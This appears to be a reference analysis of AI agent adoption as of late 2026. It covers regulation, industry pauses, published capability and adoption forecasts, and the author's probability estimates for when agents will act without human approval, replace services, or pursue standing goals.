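Governments did little in 2026 to limit what agents may do on their own. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, NDTV Profit reported. Trump had said days earlier the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

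The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a rule on autonomy. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to make it possible for people to oversee and stop those systems. However, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported. The Act does not require people to approve each action, so a firm could obey it and still leave most of an agent's work unchecked. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts duties on developers of the most advanced models but lets their customers decide how closely to supervise an agent.

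China's rules of 15 July concern AI services that imitate human interaction. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised humanlike agents before the rules took effect. An accounting agent that runs continuously but has no personality would raise a different issue from human imitation.

Older rules may restrict agents more in practice. Airline passengers must personally confirm that their bags contain no prohibited items, and United says an agent checking someone in could break federal regulations. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is reconsidering who can access bank account data as a customer's authorised representative. Its decision could give agents official access to accounts, with limits on what each agent may do.

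### Whether holding back was too expensive

In 2026, two close rivals stopped valuable work and one of them cancelled a major release, yet both kept selling products. This contradicts the strong version of the competition argument, that competition prevents any developer from holding back. Because the two companies slowed down at roughly the same time, neither gave the other much of an advantage, although Google and Meta could have gained on both.

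The pauses also gave rivals little time to gain ground. METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon doubled about every three months between August 2025 and February 2026. If OpenAI had made no progress for 11 days while a rival kept up that pace, the rival's horizon would have grown by about 9%. Over a year, it would have grown 16-fold. These figures are rough, but they show why a firm might accept a two-week pause and refuse a twelve-month one.

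Agent products, including Muse, dots and Claude Duet, kept shipping in the meantime. Developers mostly restricted training and testing, which has little immediate effect on how much authority customers give the agents they already have.

Anthropic's appeal for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" also fits the weaker premise that a firm loses some ground if it holds back alone. A company that could slow down for years without falling behind would have less need for its rivals to slow down too. The 2026 record therefore supports forecasting repeated short delays, especially after serious incidents, and OpenAI expects to pause again. That record gives much less reason to expect a leading developer to give up unsupervised agents while others sell them.

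Competition has so far given banks a reason to keep agents out, because an agent that finds better interest rates takes deposits away from them. That could reverse if customers began moving their accounts to a bank that lets their agents in. JPMorgan would then have to decide whether its security concerns were worth the lost deposits.

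## Published forecasts and what they actually forecast

The best-known AI forecasts give dates for events other than services giving way to agents, such as the point at which an AI company would rather lose its engineers than its coding tools. Each date is useful here only to the extent that the event resembles one of the five shifts. Most forecasters give a median, the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

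### Automated coders and researchers

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, so the title was not the authors' shared prediction.

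The group now forecasts three milestones. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

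| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first revision mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his assumed doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3).

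In August the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Its preferred method now starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and U − 1 doubles every D months, then

months remaining = D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1)).

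Kokotajlo's estimates are 2 for U, 20 for U* and five months for D, which gives 21 months, or spring 2028. But nobody has measured today's uplift well. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

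Extrapolations from revenue and from time horizons gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for more confidence, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit they may have favoured values that confirmed their views.

The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They convert this into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

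METR would not be surprised by an overall figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same conversion gives an AI-driven speedup of about 1.2, which is what Lifland and colleagues assume for May, so there may have been little acceleration since then. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate. Several of the inputs come from Anthropic's own accounts of its work, so the methods could all be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

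Since August the group has said that its forecasts assume developers go as fast as technically feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't go that fast in 2026, and Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause. The dates are therefore best read as the early end of the possible range.

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic wrote that in 2027 AI systems could handle tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend in time horizons holds. OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company may miss it, according to The Gentle Light. Anthropic had also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* tried to make that prediction precise enough to test, and considered it unlikely to come true.

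These capability forecasts are most informative about the usage shift. A company with an automated coder would almost certainly generate most of its text through agents, but it could pass that point years earlier, as OpenAI's staff did. The forecast dates are therefore upper limits on when the usage shift happens inside AI companies, and weaker evidence about when it happens elsewhere. They are less informative about the approval shift. A company that would give up its engineers before its AI can still keep them all and have them review the AI's work. An automated researcher would put more pressure on human review, because people might struggle to follow research that moves much faster than they can read. AI able to do all white-collar work would make displacement technically possible, but firms would still have to buy it and let it act.

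### General AI

As of July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, was October 2032. At the start of 2025 the median was about 2031, so the expected date moved later by about as much time as had passed, and the wait remained roughly six years. The median for "weakly general AI", an easier standard, was August 2028. Over a longer period, forecasts have moved earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of experts and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years, but that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

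To count as general on Metaculus' harder question, a system must pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a model car from instructions. Assembling the car requires robotics, so the question could stay open even after software agents that negotiate freight contracts had displaced half the freight industry.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does not require robots but is demanding in other ways. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. FRI regularly surveys nearly 350 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Superforecasters are people with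 unusually accurate records, such as a place in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound more confident than they were, because their answers imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%). The experts also gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 under the same condition, so their unconditional probability would reach 50% in about 2057. These calculations are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

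The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked for the date when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than the date it arrives. For example, a panellist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will dispute it for five years would answer 2040. An earlier question about slow, moderate and rapid progress had a similar form. According to comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented the answers to that question.

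Both sets of AGI dates are weak evidence about the five shifts. Firms can let an agent issue refunds without approval long before it outperforms the best tenth of surgeons at planning operations. AGI could also arrive without displacing anyone if it cost five times as much as an employee.

### Adoption

FRI also asked what share of American work hours people would spend with help from generative AI. The experts predicted 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, a prediction-market page based on the question. The market's traders had a higher median for 2030, between 20% and 25%. They gave about a 20% chance to answers outside the listed ranges, which went up to 50%.

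These figures measure how widely people use AI, including ordinary chatbots, so even a correct forecast would be weak evidence about the usage shift. The figures could also fall as the approval shift progresses. An accountant who spends an hour checking a tax return prepared by an agent has worked one assisted hour. If the firm later lets the agent file without her, that hour disappears from the count, although the agent is doing the same work with more authority.

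In June 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner published the most quoted predictions about agents. It expected agents to make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. It also expected a third of business applications to include agents by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024, and companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner sells advice to companies that buy software, so it benefits if they fear both missing out on agents and wasting money on them. It did not publish a method that would let anyone check how it reached the figures.

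Gartner's 15% prediction is the closest to a forecast of the approval shift, but it is a share of all decisions, while the approval test counts only consequential decisions that agents make or propose. Suppose a firm makes 100 consequential decisions, and agents make 15 of them alone. If agents propose another four that people approve, people are involved in four of 19 agent decisions, or 21%, and the firm passes the approval test. If agents propose another 45, people are involved in 45 of 60, or 75%, and the firm is far from passing. Gartner's prediction would be correct in both cases. Its "decisions" could also include trivial ones, such as choosing which of two spreadsheets to open, which the approval test ignores.

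An agent in a third of business applications would be mild evidence against consolidation, since the agents would be spread across many products. It would be weak evidence for the usage shift, because vendors can add an agent that nobody uses. The cancellation forecast is compatible with rapid adoption, since a company that starts ten cheap pilots and cancels five still has five agents in use.

According to TrendWatching's *Autonomous allies for all*, Deloitte, another advisory firm, predicted that 25% of companies using generative AI would start agent pilots in 2025 and 50% by 2027. Pilots are an even lower standard than applications that contain an agent. Deloitte's *AI agent orchestration* cites average market estimates of $8.5 billion for autonomous agents by 2026 and $35 billion by 2030. But Claude Code alone was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, according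 to the AI Futures Project. Either the estimates were too low, or they excluded coding agents, the kind that sells best.

The closest thing to a forecast of displacement is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which reports when panellists expected three companies with five or fewer full-time staff to be worth at least $10 billion each. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by the end of 2032, and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033. Both gave only a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Such a company would be worth at least $2 billion per employee, about 140 times the average at leading AI companies in late 2025.

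Companies like that would have to run almost entirely on software, probably with agents acting alone much of the time. They would show that autonomous firms can succeed, but they might do so by selling something new rather than by taking customers from firms that rely on bounded services. Investors could also overvalue them.

### Reasons to expect slower change

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led the computer vision team for Tesla's self-driving cars, objected to the idea that 2025 was the year of agents. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted a decade of agents instead. He meant agents that work like an employee or an intern. He argued that people would not give such a job to current agents because they don't work well enough. FutureSearch (2025) quotes his answer to a question about the bottlenecks as "Actually making it work." He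 said that agents could not remember what someone had taught them the week before, were poor at operating a computer, and made a mess of unusual code, such as a project he had just written.

Andrej Karpathy learned from working on self-driving cars that a good demonstration can come many years before a product. He called this the march of nines, in which each step from 90% to 99% to 99.9% reliability takes about as much work as the one before. If each step took two years, an agent that was 90% reliable today would need six years to reach 99.99%. In METR's data, reliability has improved much faster than that, although on tasks that are easier to score than an intern's job.

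In January 2026 Karpathy wrote that the share of his programming he left to agents had risen from about 20% to about 80% between November and December. He was still correcting the agents' work, so this fits an early usage shift in programming and doesn't contradict his forecast of a decade, which applies to something closer to the approval shift or to standing goals.

FutureSearch co-wrote the forecast of coding ability that accompanied *AI 2027*, but expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) was more sceptical, and predicted that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. If METR's November estimate is correct, that prediction is already out of date.

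The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the fullest argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built on those methods, and the adoption of those products across society. Methods can improve in months, but each industry has to discover useful products and organisations then have to change their routines, training and rules, which takes decades. For example, factories gained little from electric motors for many years because their owners at first only replaced steam engines with them. The large gains came after owners redesigned buildings and production lines around electricity.

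Firms need to rebuild less to adopt agents than factories did to adopt electric motors, because agents can use the screens and forms that people already use. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters switched to Codex within months, but that only changed which tool they used. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption is stronger where a firm must also change who is responsible for a decision, as a bank would before letting an agent approve loans.

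They also expect businesses to find poorly controlled AI too error-prone to be profitable, and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. This is effectively a forecast against the approval shift, although it has no date or number. It holds for work in which mistakes are expensive, but under the break-even rule used earlier it fails for small refunds and routine emails. Their argument is also compatible with the usage shift, since the people supervising AI would need agents to supervise.

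Naam reaches a similar conclusion from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that the time horizon of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied, and that the gap is widening. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* disagrees, estimating that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the difference isn't growing quickly. They can disagree this much because nobody outside the companies has timed people doing the same internal tasks.

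### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Programmers did start delegating real work to agents in 2025, so he was roughly right about one occupation, but he was early about most others. Even OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex until 2026. Some predictions were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which didn't happen.

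The AI Futures Project has graded its *AI 2027* scenario several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by August the estimate had risen to 70% to 90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Estimated progress therefore went from behind the scenario to ahead of it in less than a year, though the change followed a single report and relied on a different measure.

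The separate results are more useful than the average. Developers' revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast, according to one of the graders in a discussion at Second Thoughts. The authors' largest error was on public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the authors had overestimated how much AI sped up programmers in early 2025 because METR had not yet published its trial showing a slowdown. The authors chose the measures themselves and dropped some older predictions from the later grading, so a neutral judge might reach a different total.

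Press coverage exaggerated the revisions. In January 2026, after news articles said they were pushing their dates back, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead showed in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their medians for AGI had moved gradually. By April the medians were moving earlier.

Expert panels, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI, 2025). In late 2025 FRI's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years earlier than the median expert had expected. One reader pointed out that this was five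 problems out of 15 and that earlier models had collectively solved three of them, so the advance was smaller than it looked.

In spring 2026, FRI asked experts and superforecasters how long the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The experts said 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 3.1 to eight hours in about five and a half months, so progress would have to slow sharply for the experts to be right.

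Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some predictions of benchmark scores were too high, although its author doesn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much as a result. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But the review notes that someone can expect high scores and still expect human-level AI to take a long time if they doubt that the benchmarks measure it.

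### Why capability and adoption forecasts go wrong differently

A capability forecast comes true as soon as one model achieves the result, so panels that think about the typical system will tend to predict capabilities too late. Adoption requires thousands of organisations to act, and most of them don't have OpenAI's access to models or its reasons to use them. Company leaders who think about their own staff will therefore tend to predict adoption too early.

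Benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can score, which AI learns fastest. The Redwood author had expected 50% horizons on software tasks that are easy to verify to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were around 20 times as long. A forecaster who starts from benchmarks would therefore overestimate what agents can do in an office, and a panel that judges progress by ordinary office work would underestimate how well they do on easily verified tasks.

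Revenue exceeded the forecast in *AI 2027*, even though it looks like a measure of adoption. A small group of heavy users can account for most of it, just as 17% of OpenAI's organisational users generated most of the text, so revenue can grow without anyone else changing how they work. Token share behaves the same way, so forecasts of the usage shift could prove too late for the same reasons capability forecasts have. Forecasts that depend on how many people or firms change their habits are more likely to prove too early.

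### Shifts that nobody has forecast

No major published forecast directly addresses the approval shift, standing goals or displacement. Gartner's 15% forecast and the predictions of Narayanan and Kapoor come closest on approval. Only FRI's question about tiny companies comes close on displacement, and no forecast comes close on standing goals. None of these forecasters has predicted how much of a firm's software budget will go to one general agent, which the consolidation test measures.

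The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked panellists when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Such a restriction could delay capable agents, but it would not determine who approves the actions of agents already on sale. A question about the share of agents' payments that a person approves would address this, and banks could supply the data to resolve it.

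## Estimating the probability and date of each shift

The figures in this table are judgements made for this reference as of early December 2026. Each is the chance that the shift will have passed its test by the end of the year shown. The middle of each range is the best guess, and a reasonable person could defend either end from the same evidence.

| Shift | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 | Even odds by |
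|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage shift | 75–90% | 92–98% | 95–99% | Mid-2027 |
| Approval shift | 5–12% | 20–40% | 45–70% | About 2034 |
| Consolidation | 2–6% | 8–20% | 15–40% | After 2035 |
| Standing goals | 10–25% | 45–70% | 65–85% | 2030 |
| Displacement | Under 1% | 2–8% | 10–30% | After 2035 |

**Usage shift.** Agents probably generated between 25% and 45% of the three largest providers' text in mid-2026. At 25%, agent text would have to triple relative to all other text to reach half. If it doubles relative to other text every six months, that would take about nine and a half months, or less than two months starting from 45%. Use is growing faster than that among some of the heaviest users. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Few customers spend nearly that much, but a few heavy users can raise agents'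 share of all text. The shift could still come late because Google generates a lot of text in response to ordinary searches, and because providers short of servers might ration agents, which cost more to run than chatbots.

**Approval shift.** Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports a survey by the identity company Okta in which 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it, while 62% of early adopters said they would. As agents spread to more cautious people, the share of agent purchases made without review could fall even if nobody changes their mind. Businesses face stronger pressure to drop checks, and their agents take more actions. The estimates leave out payments under a dollar because people are unlikely to approve them one at a time, and they could make up most of a random sample. Agents made 68.3 million payments over blockchains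 in the third quarter of 2026, worth about five cents each, according to COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*.

**Consolidation.** Large firms have practical reasons to keep several products, such as giving departments separate permissions and not depending on one supplier. The best model also varies with the job. A tester in thezvi's *AI #196* found Google's newest Gemini models unbeatable at running an experiment and explaining the results, but preferred OpenAI's Astra for writing prose. The upper end of the 2035 range allows for bundling, since a firm that pays one bill for a general agent and a dozen related tools could pass the test without cancelling anything.

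**Standing goals.** One firm in ten is a low threshold, and the products are already on sale. ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse passed 10 million active users in November, and OpenAI has switched dots on by default for its enterprise customers. But to count by the end of 2027, a firm has to start its agent by 2 October 2027 and keep it running for 90 days. Many customers will give an always-on agent a list of errands, which doesn't count. A system that chooses its own tasks is more useful to a small shop that wants sales leads than to an accounting firm with a full calendar of client work.

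**Displacement.** The test compares market shares over three years, so passing it by the end of 2027 would require a decline that began before most agent products existed. When OpenAI researchers were asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, their median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. But they supervise their agents, so the answer shows how much a team would lose without agents but gives little evidence of how much it loses by checking their work. Most of the 10% to 30% probability for 2035 comes from the possibility that AI will be able to do nearly all office work by the early 2030s. Customers might then refuse to pay for a human to sign off on the work.

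The approval shift is the hardest of the five to put a date on. Extrapolation, historical comparison and a chain of conditional probabilities each give a rough estimate.

### Extrapolating reliability

Suppose firms will leave an agent alone with a full day's work once it succeeds 99% of the time. Under Ord's constant-failure model, the 99% time horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon, so an agent would need a 50% horizon of

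8 / 0.0145 ≈ 550 hours.

METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Going from 16 hours to 550 takes log₂(550/16) ≈ 5.1 doublings. That would take about 20 months if the time horizon doubles every four months, or about 36 months if it doubles every seven.

The true date is probably later, because measured reliability falls off faster than this model predicts. Hamilton's curve, with k at 0.6, raises the required 50% horizon from 550 hours to about 9,300. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons, gives about 2,200 hours. Going from 550 to 9,300 hours takes another 4.1 doublings, so the choice of curve alone can move the date by 16 to 29 months.

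AI systems also start from a shorter time horizon on real work than on METR's tasks. Hamilton's curve, applied to the success rates OpenAI reported for October, gives a 50% horizon of 2.5 to 3 hours on real research tasks, up from about one hour in March. The horizon doubled about every four and a half months, close to the pace on METR's tasks.

| Starting 50% horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | At one every 4 months | At one every 7 months |
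|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours on METR's tasks, spring 2026 | 550 hours | 5.1 | End of 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 16 hours on METR's tasks, spring 2026 | 9,300 hours | 9.2 | Spring 2029 | Late summer 2031 |
| 2.7 hours on OpenAI's tasks, October 2026 | 550 hours | 7.7 | Spring 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 2.7 hours on OpenAI's tasks, October 2026 | 9,300 hours | 11.8 | Autumn 2030 | Summer 2033 |

The starting point on METR's tasks is a rough estimate. The 16 hours is a lower bound, and METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that even its expanded collection of tasks was nearly saturated. If the true figure was 32 hours, the dates in the first two rows move earlier by one doubling time. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks, since METR raised its figure for GPT-5 by more than half when it changed the collection in January. Lee reports that METR's David Rein called the latest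 measurements "extremely noisy".

The human times behind the horizons are also uncertain, but METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months if each doubling takes four to seven months. The doubling time matters more, since changing it from four to seven months moves the date in the first row by 16 months.

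There are reasons to expect the pace to change in both directions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models covered this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so a trend line that includes those years makes later progress look easier than it is. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

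METR's November estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising about twice as fast as before suggests the opposite. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR also saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead. If time horizons doubled every two months as a result, 5.1 doublings would take ten months. But a benchmark index doesn't measure time horizons, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). High scores also don't guarantee acceptable work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index.

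The approval test doesn't require reliability on eight-hour tasks, because most consequential actions are short. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a day of processing refunds would count as a five-minute task done many times. If the failure rate is constant, completing five-minute tasks 99% of the time requires a 50% horizon of under six hours, which the best models have already passed on METR's tasks. If k is 0.6, it requires about 97 hours, which models would reach during 2027 on the same trends. Reliability could soon stop being the main obstacle for short, clearly specified actions.

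### How long earlier handovers took

A shift can't happen until agents are reliable enough, and it may come much later, because organisations have often kept people in charge of machines long after the machines worked. Share trading, flying and taxi driving give some idea of how long this delay can last.

In 1987 the trader Thomas Peterffy connected a computer to a Nasdaq terminal and let it trade without anyone approving the orders. When Nasdaq insisted that someone type the orders in, his engineers built a machine that pressed the keys. By 2009, high-frequency trading firms accounted for roughly 60% of American share trading, by industry estimates. The handover therefore took about 22 years. For much of that time the obstacle was that many exchanges still relied on people shouting on a trading floor. Counting from 1998, when American regulators set rules for electronic trading systems,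 the handover took 11 years.

Trading is a good comparison for jobs in which firms win business by responding faster, such as quoting freight prices, and for firms that can limit their losses automatically. It is a poor comparison for reviewing contracts, where an hour's delay does little harm.

Aviation has had autopilots for more than 110 years and still has not made the shift. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated one in 1914, and in 1947 an American military transport crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, including take-off and landing. Autopilots now fly airliners for most of their time in the air, but two pilots still watch them, which counts as supervision under the approval test. The pilots' salaries add little to the price of a full flight, and a failure can kill everyone on board. The comparison does not fit a $20 refund, but it does fit large payments and medical treatment, where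 checks also cost little relative to the possible harm.

Waymo, then Google's self-driving car project, sent a blind passenger out alone on public roads in Austin in 2015. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week by spring 2025. Uber handles about 312 million trips and orders a week, so even if Waymo has grown tenfold since spring 2025, it handles less than 1% as many. Eleven years after the Austin ride, driverless taxis are nowhere near providing a majority of rides. They need expensive cars and permission from each city, and agents need neither. But Waymo had to show that serious failures were very rare before it could remove the driver, and a bank would need to show the same before letting an agent move customers' money.

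Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and people tend to remember the handovers that happened. The cases roughly suggest a late date. Working agents were on sale by early 2025, and adding the 11 and 22 years from the trading case gives 2036 and 2047. Agents should spread faster than that because they run on computers that firms already own and can do part of the installation themselves, such as writing the program that connects them to a firm's accounts. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters started using Codex within months. The estimate of even odds by 2034 is therefore somewhat earlier than the faster trading date, but much later than most of the dates from extrapolation.

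### Three conditions for the approval shift

For the approval shift to happen by the end of 2030, agents have to be reliable enough for most kinds of consequential action (R), organisations have to remove the check on most of those actions (C), and no law, insurer or developer may stop them (N). The probability of all three is

P(R) × P(C given R) × P(N given R and C).

A reasonable value for reliability is 0.75, because five of the eight dates in the extrapolation table fall before the end of 2030 and short actions should become reliable sooner than day-long ones.

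A probability of 0.50 is reasonable for removing the check. The break-even rule favours dropping checks on small, frequent actions, which make up most of the actions counted. But firms are slow to change who is responsible for a mistake, and some banks' new terms make customers bear the loss if an agent exceeds its authority. A spending limit is one way to address this. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, so one decision in advance can replace many approvals.

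The chance that nothing stops them is about 0.75. The rules adopted by late 2026 mostly leave firms free to decide which of an agent's actions to approve. Mother Jones reports that even requirements for independent audits are developing slowly, through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. But a serious accident could change that within four years.

The result is 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.75 ≈ 0.28. Changing one factor at a time shows how much each matters.

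| Factor | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are reliable enough | 0.55 | 21% | 0.90 | 34% |
| Organisations remove the check | 0.30 | 17% | 0.70 | 39% |
| Nothing stops them | 0.55 | 21% | 0.90 | 34% |

The result is 9% with all three factors at their low values and 57% with all three at their high values. The factor that matters most, whether organisations remove the check, also has the least direct evidence.

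Treating the conditions as independent would give a wrong answer, because each one affects the next. Suppose agents have a 75% chance of being reliable, and organisations have a 50% chance of removing checks if agents are reliable and a 10% chance if they aren't. The overall chance that organisations remove checks is then 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.40. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.40 to get the chance of both conditions would count the risk of unreliable agents twice and give 0.30, when the correct figure is 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375.

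The chance that nothing stops unsupervised agents, by contrast, is lower in the chain than overall. It might be 0.85 overall, but the chain uses 0.75 because accidents will be more common and governments more likely to act if most organisations have already removed their checks. Multiplying the three overall chances gives 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.85 ≈ 0.26. This is close to 0.28 only because one error lowers the product and the other raises it.

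The chain also leaves out firms that stop checking agents' work before the agents are reliable enough, because reviewers are bored or because someone else bears the harm from mistakes. If this has a 10% chance of happening when agents are unreliable, and a 60% chance of continuing after the accidents that follow, it adds 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.60, or 1.5 percentage points. That brings the total to about 30%, the middle of the range in the table.

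### Updating on Black Friday sales

None of the chain's three values relied on how much agents buy, so shopping data from late November can serve as a separate test. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that agents placed $20 million of orders through Link, the digital wallet of payments company Stripe, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days in 2025. The two figures cover different years, and Link is only part of Stripe, but agents' share was plainly tiny, on the order of 0.05%.

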